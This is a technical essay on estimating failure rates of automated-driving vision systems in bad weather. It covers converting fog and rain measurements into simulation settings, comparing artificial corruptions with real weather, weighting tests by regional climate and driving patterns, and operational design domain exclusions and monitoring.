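Combinatorial testing ignores how often conditions occur. The tester lists the conditions and the values each can take, then chooses a small set of tests in which every combination of t values from different conditions occurs at least once. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures.

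*ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing automated driving, applies this to weather, road layout and manoeuvre. With three values of each, there are 27 possible scenarios, but nine well-chosen ones cover every pair of values. Each kind of weather appears in three of the nine tests, however rare it is. By contrast, 1,000 tests drawn from region A's profile would probably contain no fog below 50 m.

Coverage can also identify difficult images. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features, such as the digit and its average brightness, and checked whether every pair of these values also occurred in the training images. With digits rotated 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of the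 images whose pairs had all occurred in training and 18% of the rest.

They present this as a rebuttal of critics who had found no relation between coverage and errors on natural images, but it is only a partial rebuttal because those critics were discussing coverage of a network's internal layers. The result also depended on the choice of features. When the researchers left out the one feature that responded to rotation, coverage no longer tracked the network's errors.

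Wiesbrock replies that combinatorial testing suits software in which a programmer can find and fix each bug. A neural network will always make some errors, and nobody can fix them one by one, so the relevant measure is its error rate in use. A set of tests that covers every pair of values does not reflect that rate.

Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector on images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They chose images to cover every combination of two, three or four labels and compared the results with those from random samples of the same size. The more labels they combined, the less the selected images resembled the original collection. They concluded that testing on images chosen this way will never reproduce the developer's quality figures.

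Wiesbrock's later report explains how to reweight combinatorial results to match a profile, provided the tests cover every class that occurs, so "never" is too strong. The experiment shows that the raw pass rate of a combinatorial test is a poor estimate of reliability. The failures found this way can still be useful, because developers can retrain on them, as Zhao and colleagues propose.

Both approaches can miss sudden changes in a network's behaviour. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that object detectors can react drastically to slight changes in the weather. Passing one test in "rain, junction, left turn" is therefore little evidence that the detector will work in different rain at the same junction, and a combinatorial test suite may include only one test of that combination. Random sampling from the profile produces many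 tests of common combinations, but few or none of rare ones.

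## From measured weather to transformation parameters

Weather services record rain in millimetres per hour and visibility in metres, but an image transformation takes a setting c. A tester who knows how often it rains at 10 mm per hour may therefore still not know which setting makes a photograph look like that rain. The tester needs a rule, c = g(w), that converts a measurement w into a setting, and can then weight each setting by how often the matching weather occurs.

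The rule breaks down if the setting has no physical meaning, or if the measurement leaves out something that changes the picture.

### Fog from a visibility in metres

Fog comes closest to having a workable rule. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from Germany and neighbouring countries. At each pixel x, they mixed the original colour R(x) with the colour of the fog, L:

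I(x) = R(x) t(x) + L (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = e^(−βℓ(x))

Here ℓ(x) is the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows, and β is the extinction coefficient, which is calculated from the visibility. The collection has five versions, with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m.

At a visibility of 100 m, a car 10 m away keeps 74% of its contrast, one 50 m away keeps 22%, and one 100 m away keeps 5%. But the fog in ImageNet-C fades cars regardless of their distance.

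The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated the distances from pairs of photographs taken side by side, then filled in the gaps. They trained a network on the resulting images and tested it on 101 real foggy photographs, measuring how well its labelled regions overlapped the true ones. It scored 37.8% with their careful gap-filling, 36.2% with a cruder method and 34.9% with no fog training. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by generating whole scenes by computer, so every distance is known.

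The formula also assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that its colour is constant across the picture, which generally holds only in daytime. It works badly on sunny photographs because sharp shadows remain visible under the fog. For their high-quality set, Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only the 550 of 3,475 photographs that were overcast and in which the program had correctly taken the fog's colour from the sky. The fog looks better in this set, but the set contains only about a sixth of the original scenes, all of them overcast.

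Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, built a program that takes visibility in metres as input. They point out that real fog tends to keep vehicles and pedestrians off the streets. A clear-day image of a busy street with fog added therefore shows more traffic than a car would usually meet in fog, even if every pixel value matches the formula.

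The available presets may also miss the conditions that matter most. *SynFog* (2024) bases its settings on visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m, and the Cityscapes versions go no lower than 50 m. Neither covers the densest band in the two-region example, where both systems fail most often.

### Rain from millimetres per hour

Rain is harder to simulate because raindrops are large enough for a camera to see individually. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) therefore treats distant and nearby drops separately. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, extended that work. In their program, distant drops fade the scene as fog does. The share of light that gets through is

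e^(−0.312 R^0.67 d)

where R is the rain rate in mm per hour and d is the distance, which has to be in kilometres for the results to make sense. Rain at 50 mm per hour, which counts as heavy, then gives a visibility of about 700 m. An extreme 200 mm per hour gives about 280 m. Judged by this fading alone, a violent storm is no worse than light fog.

The program simulates the path of each nearby drop wider than 1 mm and draws the drop as a streak. The streaks also depend on the camera's exposure time and the car's speed. Where the speed was unknown, Tremblay and colleagues sampled it uniformly, from 0 to 50 km/h for city scenes and from 0 to 100 km/h for mixed ones. A rain test defined in physical units can therefore still include an assumed uniform distribution.

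This method produces curves of performance against rainfall rate in mm per hour, which a tester can combine with rainfall records. The curves for different networks cross. ESPNet, which labels the regions of a street scene, ranked among the top three of six networks in clear weather but came last at 200 mm per hour, where it had lost 85% of its score.

However, the program draws only falling rain, not wet roads, reflections or dark clouds. Tremblay and colleagues added these with a second network trained on real rainy photographs, and the error of a system that estimates distances rose by 80 to 100% at the same rain rate. The rain rate alone therefore doesn't determine the failure rate. A road can also stay wet after the rain has stopped, when a rain gauge reads zero.

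The real rainy photographs the researchers used showed blurred drops on the lens but no visible falling rain. Nobody had recorded how hard it was raining, so they could not compare real and artificial rain at the same rainfall rate.

The averaging time matters too. An hourly total of 20 mm could come from steady rain or from six minutes at 200 mm per hour. Suppose a system fails on 2% of images in dry weather, 4% at 20 mm per hour and 50% at 200 mm per hour. Its failure rate over the hour is 4% in the steady rain, and in the cloudburst it is

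0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

A tester who has only hourly totals would use 4% for both.

### One rain rate, many drop sizes

*Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (Met Office and National Physical Laboratory, 2024) shows that a single rain rate can correspond to a very wide range of signal losses for a 77 GHz car radar. Rain absorbs and scatters the radar beam, and the loss depends strongly on the size of the drops. The researchers calculated both the rain rate and the signal loss from each set of drop sizes measured at their test site in Cardington and by a network of 14 instruments across the UK.

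Engineers often assume a standard mix of drop sizes for each rain rate, which gives one loss per rate. None of the Cardington measurements exceeded that loss, but some from elsewhere did. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the difference comes from mountain rain, which cannot occur at Cardington because the site is flat and low-lying. If they are right, a radar tested only at Cardington would do worse than expected on a mountain road, even at a rain rate the test had covered.

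The size of these losses doesn't carry over to cameras, because the radar's wavelength is about 4 mm, similar to the width of a large raindrop, and visible light's is thousands of times smaller. But the underlying problem also affects cameras, and the Met Office and NPL researchers say it affects all sensors. A drop blocks light roughly in proportion to its cross-section but contributes to the rain rate in proportion to its volume times its falling speed. Drops 2 mm wide fall at about 6.5 m/s and drops 1 mm wide at about 4 m/s, so it takes 13 times as many of the small drops to produce the same rain rate. Each small drop blocks a quarter as much light, so the extinction coefficient is about three times as high. Tremblay and colleagues used drop sizes recorded in Ottawa, so their settings may not suit a region with finer rain.

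A tester can estimate an average failure rate without knowing the drop sizes on every day of the weather record, as long as the test draws drop sizes in the proportions that occur at each rain rate in that region.

Even with real water, the actual rain rate can differ from the nominal one. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that at CARISSMA, an outdoor test site with artificial rain, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour on average. If a tester records a system's failures at the nominal 50 when the actual rate is 31, the system will seem more robust than it is. The rain can also vary within a test area. In Xia and colleagues' own 2.4 by 7.2 m rain area, one test path matched natural rain of 11.5 mm per hour and another matched 8.3.

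### Frost and snow without units

ImageNet-C simulates frost by blending a randomly chosen picture of frost into the photograph. The setting that controls the blend has no physical unit, and weather stations don't measure it, so even better weather records would not supply values for it. Ice on a lens depends on temperature, but also on whether the lens is heated, where the car stood overnight and when someone last cleaned the lens. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* notes that benchmark designers made such weather effects to stress models, whereas physical simulations aim to reproduce real atmospheric conditions.

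If an effect's parameters have no physical units, a tester can make the effect more plausible by comparing it with real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that count people in crowds, does this for rain and snow. For each kind of weather, it uses two measures of appearance that distinguish that weather from clear conditions, and it requires every artificial severity level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather images on those measures. This helps set the range, but it doesn't show how often each level occurs. *CrowdCC* also states that the check doesn't establish whether systems would rank the same way in real weather.

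The detector maps in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* also lack units, since they set fog, rain and snowfall on a scale from 0 to 1. A buyer can't compare such a map with local weather records until someone establishes what visibility a fog level of 0.5 represents.

### Inferring the settings from images

A tester could also work backwards from photographs taken by a fleet of cars. If software could identify the transformation settings that would reproduce each photograph, the tester would have the parameter distribution without converting weather records.

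In *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024) generated 635,000 images with random weather in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained networks to infer six settings from each image: cloud, fog, rain, standing water, wind and the height of the sun. Very different settings can produce almost identical images, and the average of two such settings can produce an image unlike either. The networks therefore output a joint probability distribution over the six settings instead of a single best guess. They use a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into a complicated one.

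Halin and colleagues describe the weather in a set of images by averaging the distributions for the individual images. In one trial, they used 1,000 images whose fog and rain settings clustered around three combinations. The estimate gave high probability to all three but still differed significantly from the true distribution. The researchers attribute the difference to the information that a camera loses.

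The averaging probably adds an error of its own. Because the training images had uniformly distributed weather, the network leans towards uniform weather whenever an image is ambiguous. Suppose fog occurs 10% of the time and half of all images, foggy or clear, are too ambiguous to judge. If the network gives each ambiguous image a 50% chance of fog, the estimated frequency is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

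The tester can reduce this error by repeating the calculation, using each estimate as the next starting assumption. Starting from 30% instead of 50% gives 20%, then 15%, then 12.5%, and the estimates approach 10%.

This correction works only if the network's probabilities are otherwise sound, and all nine versions that Halin and colleagues trained were overconfident. They tested the method only on images from the CARLA simulator, where the true settings were known. CARLA's fog and rain settings range from 0 to 100%, so the inferred distribution would suit a test in CARLA but would not directly give visibilities or rain rates.

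### Artificial corruptions compared with real bad weather

A tester could accept settings without units if systems that did well on artificial weather also did well in real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this for networks that label the regions of a street scene in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They list 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor trained on Cityscapes, ranging from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023).

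They tested the networks on Cityscapes photographs altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, all at severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. They also used ACDC, which contains real street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The score was again the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

The table gives the correlation ρ, across networks, between the artificial and real scores. The last column converts ρ into the chance that the artificial test puts two randomly chosen networks in the same order as their real scores. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, this chance is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

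| Artificial test | Real photographs | Correlation | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, and that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. The average and the snow result support the first conclusion. The fog result is much weaker, since a coin toss would give the right order 50% of the time. With 26 networks, the 95% confidence interval for the fog correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.65, so the data don't rule out zero correlation. Related networks also tend to behave alike, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

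The fog result may be weak because the overlay doesn't account for distance. The study didn't include fog calculated from distance, so it can't show whether such fog would do better. The brightness result is less surprising, because that corruption makes images lighter and night makes them darker. None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain, so the study doesn't directly compare artificial rain with real rain.

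How realistic an image looks is a poor guide to how useful it is as a test. Agnihotri and colleagues note that the artificial snow looks different from real snow, yet it had the highest correlation. In Mohamed and Huang's study, people preferred the new fog to fog from an established method in 93% of comparisons. But with the usual training settings, detectors trained first on the new fog and then on real fog did worse on real fog than detectors trained only on real fog. They did slightly better once the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold.

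### Why a good ranking doesn't give a failure rate

Suppose three systems fail on 4%, 6% and 8% of artificial images and on 14%, 21% and 28% of real ones. The correlation between the two sets of failure rates is 1, and the artificial test ranks the systems correctly, but its failure rates are too low by a factor of 3.5. This error doesn't affect the correlation, which stays the same if all the scores on one test are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant.

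Agnihotri and colleagues also compared many networks at a single severity, but to calculate R(P), a tester needs to know how a system's failure rate changes with severity. A corruption could rank networks well at level 3 and still make failures rise too quickly or too slowly as the weather gets worse.

In the driver-assistance benchmark by Lambertenghi and colleagues, SegFormer averaged 0.56 under a fog overlay but scored only 0.365 in fog that a graphics engine drew as part of the scene. The overlay's harshest level gave a score of 0.29, so some lower strength would give the same score as the engine's fog. A tester could find that strength only by also testing on the engine's fog, and a different network might need a different strength.

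*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from Agnihotri's group, adds corruptions that depend on distance. Object detectors performed reasonably well under most corruptions at severity 3 but failed almost completely in the distance-dependent fog.

The effect of an overlay also depends on the task. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that a snow overlay lowered SegFormer's score only from 0.66 to 0.64. They also tested a lane-keeping network in two simulators. Without snow, it completed every run in both. With the overlay, it completed 30% of its runs in one simulator and 96% in the other, though they had trained a separate version for each.

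Overlays can still be useful for training. After Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained SegFormer on their overlays, its score rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in the engine's fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in its rain.

### Correct weather with the wrong images

If artificial fog doesn't affect a system as real fog does, the test gives the wrong failure rate even with perfect weather records. Suppose the failure rates given earlier for System 1 are its rates in real weather. In foggy region B it then fails on 2.35% of images. Suppose also that a tester uses a fog overlay that is too easy:

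| Visibility | Frequency in region B | Fails in real weather | Fails in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 m | 85% | 1% | 1% |
| 200 to 1,000 m | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| 50 to 200 m | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| below 50 m | 1% | 60% | 25% |

The test gives 1.54%. Under a limit of 2%, System 1 would pass when it should fail. If Q(w) is the true frequency of weather w, the error is

Σ Q(w) [r_test(w) − r_real(w)]

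which here is −0.81 percentage points. The overlay is too easy in every fog band, so the test would underestimate the failure rate in any region with fog. More years of weather data would only make the wrong figure more precise. If an overlay were too easy in some bands and too hard in others, the errors might cancel in one region and not in another.

To correct the error, the tester needs real photographs with measured visibility. *FogDrive* recommends checking its results against real measurements before applying them to real fog. With 300 independent photographs from the 50 to 200 m visibility band, a tester could measure System 1's 15% failure rate to within about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the 6% estimated with the overlay is too low.

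## Autonomous driving in different regions

An automated car in Detroit drives in snow every winter, while one in New Orleans may not for decades, and one in San Francisco has to handle sea fog instead. Each city therefore needs its own parameter range and probability weights, even if every transformed image looks exactly like real weather.

| City | The tested range should include | The weights depend on |
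|---|---|---|
| Detroit | falling snow, covered and icy roads, low winter sun | how much driving takes place in snow each winter |
| San Francisco | dense coastal fog | how long the fog lasts in each district |
| New Orleans | snow, if the car may drive in it | a snowfall about once in 100 years |

The New Orleans figure comes from *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), an article by the driverless taxi company Waymo. If each such snowfall affects the roads for three days, and snow affects Detroit's roads for 30 days a year, then snow gets a weight of 0.008% in New Orleans and 8.2% in Detroit, about a thousand times as much.

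Testers can calculate the daylight from the latitude. On the shortest day of the year, the sun is up for 9.1 hours in Detroit, 9.5 in San Francisco and 10.2 in New Orleans. Its height above the horizon at noon that day is

90° − latitude − 23.4°

or 24°, 29° and 37°. A Detroit test therefore needs more darkness and more low sun in winter, often combined with snow.

### From climate to weather while driving

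Climate records give the share of hours with fog at a weather station. The weights should be the shares of driving time a car spends in each condition, and these can be quite different from the shares in climate records.

Weather station data may not match the conditions where a car is driving. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) explains that weather stations are typically at airports, and that conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ greatly from those in the city's Sunset district, a short distance away. Weather radar also misses some of the drizzle that wets the roads. Waymo therefore uses its cars as mobile weather stations. It calibrated a visibility measure from the cars' sensors against dedicated visibility sensors, and combined the readings into a map that tracks fog as it comes in from the Pacific and clears later in the morning.

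A fleet's own records, however, cover weather only where and when its cars drive. If the company suspends service in dense fog, its records will contain too little data on dense fog to plan a service that continues through it.

The hours of service matter as well. In an invented region, fog occurs in 12% of the hours between midnight and 8 a.m. and 1.5% of the other hours. That is 5% of all hours. A taxi that does 10% of its driving between midnight and 8 a.m. spends

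0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1.5% = 2.6%

of its driving time in fog. A night truck that does 70% of its driving in those hours spends 8.9% of its time in fog. A tester who used the climate figure of 5% would give fog twice the right weight for the taxi and little more than half the right weight for the truck.

The tester also has to choose whether to weight conditions by driving time or by distance. If a car spends 5% of its driving time in fog and halves its speed there, fog accounts for only 2.6% of its miles. Time is the better basis for a failure rate per image, because a camera takes the same number of images per second at any speed. Demand can also change the weights. Waymo expects people to need rides most in winter, when being outdoors is less appealing, so snow may make up a larger share of a taxi fleet's driving than of the year.

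### Why accident records are a poor source of weights

Accident records cover whole regions and describe real driving, but they combine how often a condition occurs with how badly human drivers cope with it. If P(c) is the share of driving in condition c and a(c) is the accident rate there, the share of accidents in that condition is

P(c) a(c) / Σ P(c) a(c)

Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving and people crash five times as often in it as in other conditions. Fog then accounts for 4.8% of accidents. A tester who used 4.8% as the weight for fog would overstate how often it occurs almost fivefold, because the accident figure also reflects human drivers' difficulty with fog, which the vision system may not share.

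Police in the German state of Saxony recorded 1,286,109 road accidents between 2004 and 2014. Researchers searched the reports and found 374 accidents in which bad weather or glare had limited the driver's view. These accidents had 417 causes in total, including fog (237), sun glare (61), rain (60) and falling snow (22). Weighting test conditions by these counts would give fog 57% and rain 14%, although drivers in Saxony surely spend more time in rain than in fog.

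The counts also depend heavily on what qualifies as a weather accident. The 374 cases are 0.03% of all accidents in Saxony, whereas more than one in five US crashes are related to weather, according to *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration. This 700-fold difference is probably due to the definitions rather than the weather, since the Saxony search was limited to reports that mentioned poor visibility.

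The Saxony reports are more useful for choosing the range because they describe situations that tests should include, such as a pedestrian hidden behind an umbrella. In 49% of the 374 accidents, the driver lost control of the vehicle, often on a wet or snow-covered road. Tests with altered images can't reproduce this loss of control, because they change only how the road looks.

### Heavy snow in a warm region

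A tester in a warm region can give heavy snow a low weight, leave it out of the test, or exclude it from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to work. These choices can produce almost the same failure rate but have different consequences for the car.

| Treatment of heavy snow | May the car drive in it? | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight | Yes | How well the system sees in snow |
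| Left out of the test | Yes | None |
| Excluded from the ODD | No | Whether the car recognises snow and stops safely |

If the system fails on 1% of images in ordinary weather and 40% in heavy snow, including heavy snow at its New Orleans weight of 0.008% raises the average failure rate by only 0.003 percentage points. The average therefore rounds to 1.00% under all three treatments.

But when snow arrives, it affects every car in the city on the same day, and each fails on 40% of its images. A tester can learn this in advance by giving snow a low weight instead of leaving it out, and by measuring it separately.

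Even if a car's operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow, testers still have to check that the car recognises it. Waymo simulated the New Orleans snowfall to expose its driving system to an event that its cars would almost never encounter there.

### Operational domain and operational design domain

Leaving snow out of a test is easy to confuse with excluding it from the operational design domain (ODD), partly because the standard definition of an ODD doesn't specify the larger set from which the developer selects conditions. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) calls that larger set the operational domain: the physical surroundings in which vehicles drive, including terrain, roads, weather and traffic.

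Shakeri describes the surroundings by attributes A₁ to Aₙ, such as road type and the presence of pedestrians, each with a set of possible values D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is every combination of those values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An operational domain with three road types and pedestrians either present or absent has six elements. An operational design domain (ODD) specification is a list of statements about the domain's attributes, for example "the road is a motorway" and "no pedestrians are present". The ODD is the part of the operational domain that satisfies all the statements.

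Shakeri's basic rule is that a specification permits every value of any attribute it doesn't mention. Under this rule, a developer in a warm city who never considered snow has approved the car for whiteout conditions. Shakeri notes that stricter rules are possible, but a developer who wants to exclude snow should say so explicitly.

ISO 34503, the international standard on specifying operational design domains (ODDs), lists attributes that a developer can use to describe an ODD. Shakeri argues that the standard is wrong to call this list an "ODD taxonomy", because the list describes the operational domain. Snow and road types are features of the world, whereas an ODD is specific to one vehicle and changes when its engineers add a sensor.

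A tester still has to add frequencies. If P(c) is the share of driving in condition c across the whole operational domain, the weights inside the ODD are

P(c | ODD) = P(c) / P(ODD)

and every condition outside the ODD has a weight of zero. Narrowing the ODD therefore changes the measured failure rate, because the remaining conditions receive all the weight.

### How an exclusion improves the result

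In the invented fog example, System 1 fails on 2.35% of images in foggy region B, too many for a regulator whose limit is 2%. The manufacturer now excludes visibility below 50 m from the ODD. This removes 1% of the driving, in which the system failed on 60% of images. The new failure rate is

(0.85 × 1% + 0.10 × 3% + 0.04 × 15%) / 0.99 = 1.77%

and System 1 passes without any change to the software.

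The manufacturer would get the same 1.77% by leaving dense fog out of the test while still letting the car drive in it. A regulator can't tell from the number alone which of these the manufacturer did.

In region A, the same exclusion lowers the failure rate only from 1.09% to 1.06%, because such dense fog is rare there. With this exclusion, a service that would otherwise run around the clock has to stop for about 88 hours a year in region B and 4 hours in region A. A manufacturer should report the share of driving time it has excluded along with the failure rate, because a car could achieve an excellent failure rate by operating only in good weather.

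Excluding dense fog can still be the right decision. People also stop driving when they can't see, and a taxi company can cancel rides more easily than it can fix a system that fails on 60% of images. The resulting lower failure rate is accurate as long as the car stays out of dense fog.

### Detecting the edge of the ODD

To stay out of fog, a car needs operational design domain (ODD) monitoring, which checks whether current conditions satisfy the specification. ISO 34503, as Shakeri quotes it, calls this essential for deciding when the car should carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as stopping safely, or ask a person to take over.

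Suppose the monitor misses a share m of the dense fog in region B, and the car keeps driving in it. The failure rate becomes

(1.75% + m × 0.60%) / (0.99 + 0.01m)

With a perfect monitor, m is 0 and the rate is 1.77%. The rate rises to 1.89% when m is 20% and reaches the 2% limit when m is about 40%, so the monitor has to recognise at least about 60% of the dense fog.

That calculation assumes that the vision system fails equally often in fog the monitor misses and fog it recognises. This may be too optimistic if the system and the monitor rely on the same camera. If the vision system failed on every image of missed fog, the monitor would have to recognise about 77% of all fog.

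A monitor also has to react quickly. At 100 km/h, a car covers 100 m in 3.6 seconds. If visibility drops from 200 m to 40 m over that distance, a monitor that takes five seconds to detect the change reliably will raise the alarm after the car has entered the dense fog. The developer can set the monitor to react earlier, but it will then also stop the car in some fog that the system could have handled.

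US regulators are investigating this kind of monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of vehicles under investigation at about 2.41 million.

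Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis of Tesla's FSD, the stage that typically precedes a recall, and that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It focuses on whether FSD can detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents that may be connected to the problem, one of them fatal, and six more crashes under review. In several cases, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the detection system might have affected three of the incidents if the cars had had it. The inquiry was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

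The regulator has not yet concluded that the system is defective. Calculating a failure rate from the nine incidents would also require knowing how far the cars drove in fog, glare and dust. But the inquiry's focus shows that poor visibility remains the manufacturer's concern even when the system isn't meant to handle it alone.

### What the rules require

Regulations can force a manufacturer to exclude some conditions. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri) gives an example based on UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. At speeds of up to 130 km/h, the car must be able to detect what is ahead from at least 150 m away.

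The researchers measured the detection range of two sensor set-ups in the simulator CARLA:

| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar (laser ranging) | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

The camera-only car does not meet the required range at night, so the manufacturer excludes night driving at that speed from the car's operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer could instead add a lidar or limit the car to a lower speed at night, which would reduce the required range.

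The amount of driving this exclusion removes depends on latitude and season. In Detroit, the sun is down for about 15 hours a day in late December and 9 hours in late June. In winter, the exclusion would make the car useless for many commuters, even if it performed well in daylight.

Eichenseer and colleagues exclude unsafe conditions first so that they can test the vision system under fewer conditions, but the monitor then has to recognise each excluded condition. A clock and a map are enough to recognise nightfall, but fog with a visibility of just under 50 m is harder to recognise.

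On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a companion proposal that requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

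GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* reports that the working group behind the rules left a common scheme for describing ODDs to a later stage. Until it exists, two manufacturers may both exclude "heavy snow" and mean different things. In 2019, Neumeister and Pape called for measurable ODD limits and clarity about who decides whether current and forecast weather falls within them. Manufacturers can use the attributes in ISO 34503 in the meantime, but they also need to state a threshold, such as a visibility in metres, and how often their cars would encounter conditions beyond it.

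### Waymo's move into snowy cities

Waymo's expansion is an example of a changing operational profile. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the company began opening its driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities. A driving system built for the same purpose thus began operating in snowy, mild and subtropical cities at about the same time.

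*Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reports that Waymo began testing cars without drivers in downtown Detroit in October. Tesla's robotaxis had joined them by November. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) notes that both companies had largely operated in warmer climates. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, so a camera's failure rate in snow covers only part of Waymo's system.

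Waymo prepared for the change by driving in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. By October 2025 it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, and more than 100 million fully autonomous miles in total. Suppose the snowy total was 50,000 miles and included no serious failure. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of miles:

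3 / 50,000 = 1 failure per 17,000 miles

One hundred million miles without a failure would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 per 33 million miles. The limit for snow would be far too weak to show that a car is safe, and the miles driven in snow cover everything from a light dusting to a whiteout. Some of those miles were probably also driven with older versions of the software.

Waymo uses test tracks and simulation to gather more evidence about rare conditions, such as losing grip on ice. It also sets guidelines for when its cars will operate based on local conditions, which in effect restricts the operational design domain (ODD) locally. Waymo's two articles don't give failure rates for different kinds of weather, so an outsider can't combine its results with Detroit's weather to estimate how well the cars will perform there.

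### Reweighting one test for several regions

A company with 14 cities doesn't need 14 separate tests. It can run one test and then reweight the results for each city. Let q(c) be the share of tests in condition c and p(c) the share of driving in that condition in the target region. Each result gets the weight

w(c) = p(c) / q(c)

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests divided by the sum of all the weights.

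Suppose the company runs 1,000 tests in each of the four visibility bands, so q is 25% for each band. For region B, the weights from the clearest band to the foggiest are 3.4, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.04. A failure in clear air counts 85 times as much as one in the densest fog, because clear air is 85 times as common in the region. For region A, the company reuses the same test results with different weights.

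The test must cover every condition that occurs in the target region. If q(c) is zero and p(c) is not, the weight is infinite and there are no results to reweight. As Wiesbrock notes, the tester must also recalculate the statistical significance of the reweighted results. Labelling old tests with missing details, such as visibility, is easier than collecting a new representative set.

Covering a condition with only a few tests isn't enough. If the company draws 4,000 tests in region A's proportions, it can expect two in the densest fog. If it then uses the results to estimate the failure rate in region B, a failure in one of those two tests raises the estimate by half a percentage point.

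The table compares three ways of dividing 4,000 tests of System 1. It includes a third invented region, a mountain pass where the four bands make up 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the driving. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, assuming each band gets its expected number of tests.

| Division of the tests | Tests below 50 m | Region A (rate 1.09%) | Region B (rate 2.35%) | Mountain pass (rate 10.1%) |
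|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers in each band | 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| As in region A | 2 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 4.2 |
| As in region B | 40 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

Tests divided for region B, the foggy region, also give a good estimate for region A, the clear one, because 85% of them are still in clear air. Tests divided for region A include so little fog that they give a poor estimate for region B and an almost useless one for the mountain pass.

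Equal numbers never give the most precise estimate for region A or B, but they give a usable one in all three places. They suit a company that doesn't yet know where it will expand. A company that will operate only in regions A and B should use region B's proportions.

### A misleading measure of sample size

Testers often summarise the loss of precision from reweighting as an effective sample size:

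n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

This equals the actual number of tests if all the weights are equal, but it is much smaller if a few tests have very large weights, because those tests dominate the estimate.

For region B, tests drawn as in region A have a larger effective sample size than tests divided equally, about 1,660 against 1,360, but their standard error is more than twice as large, 0.63 points against 0.28.

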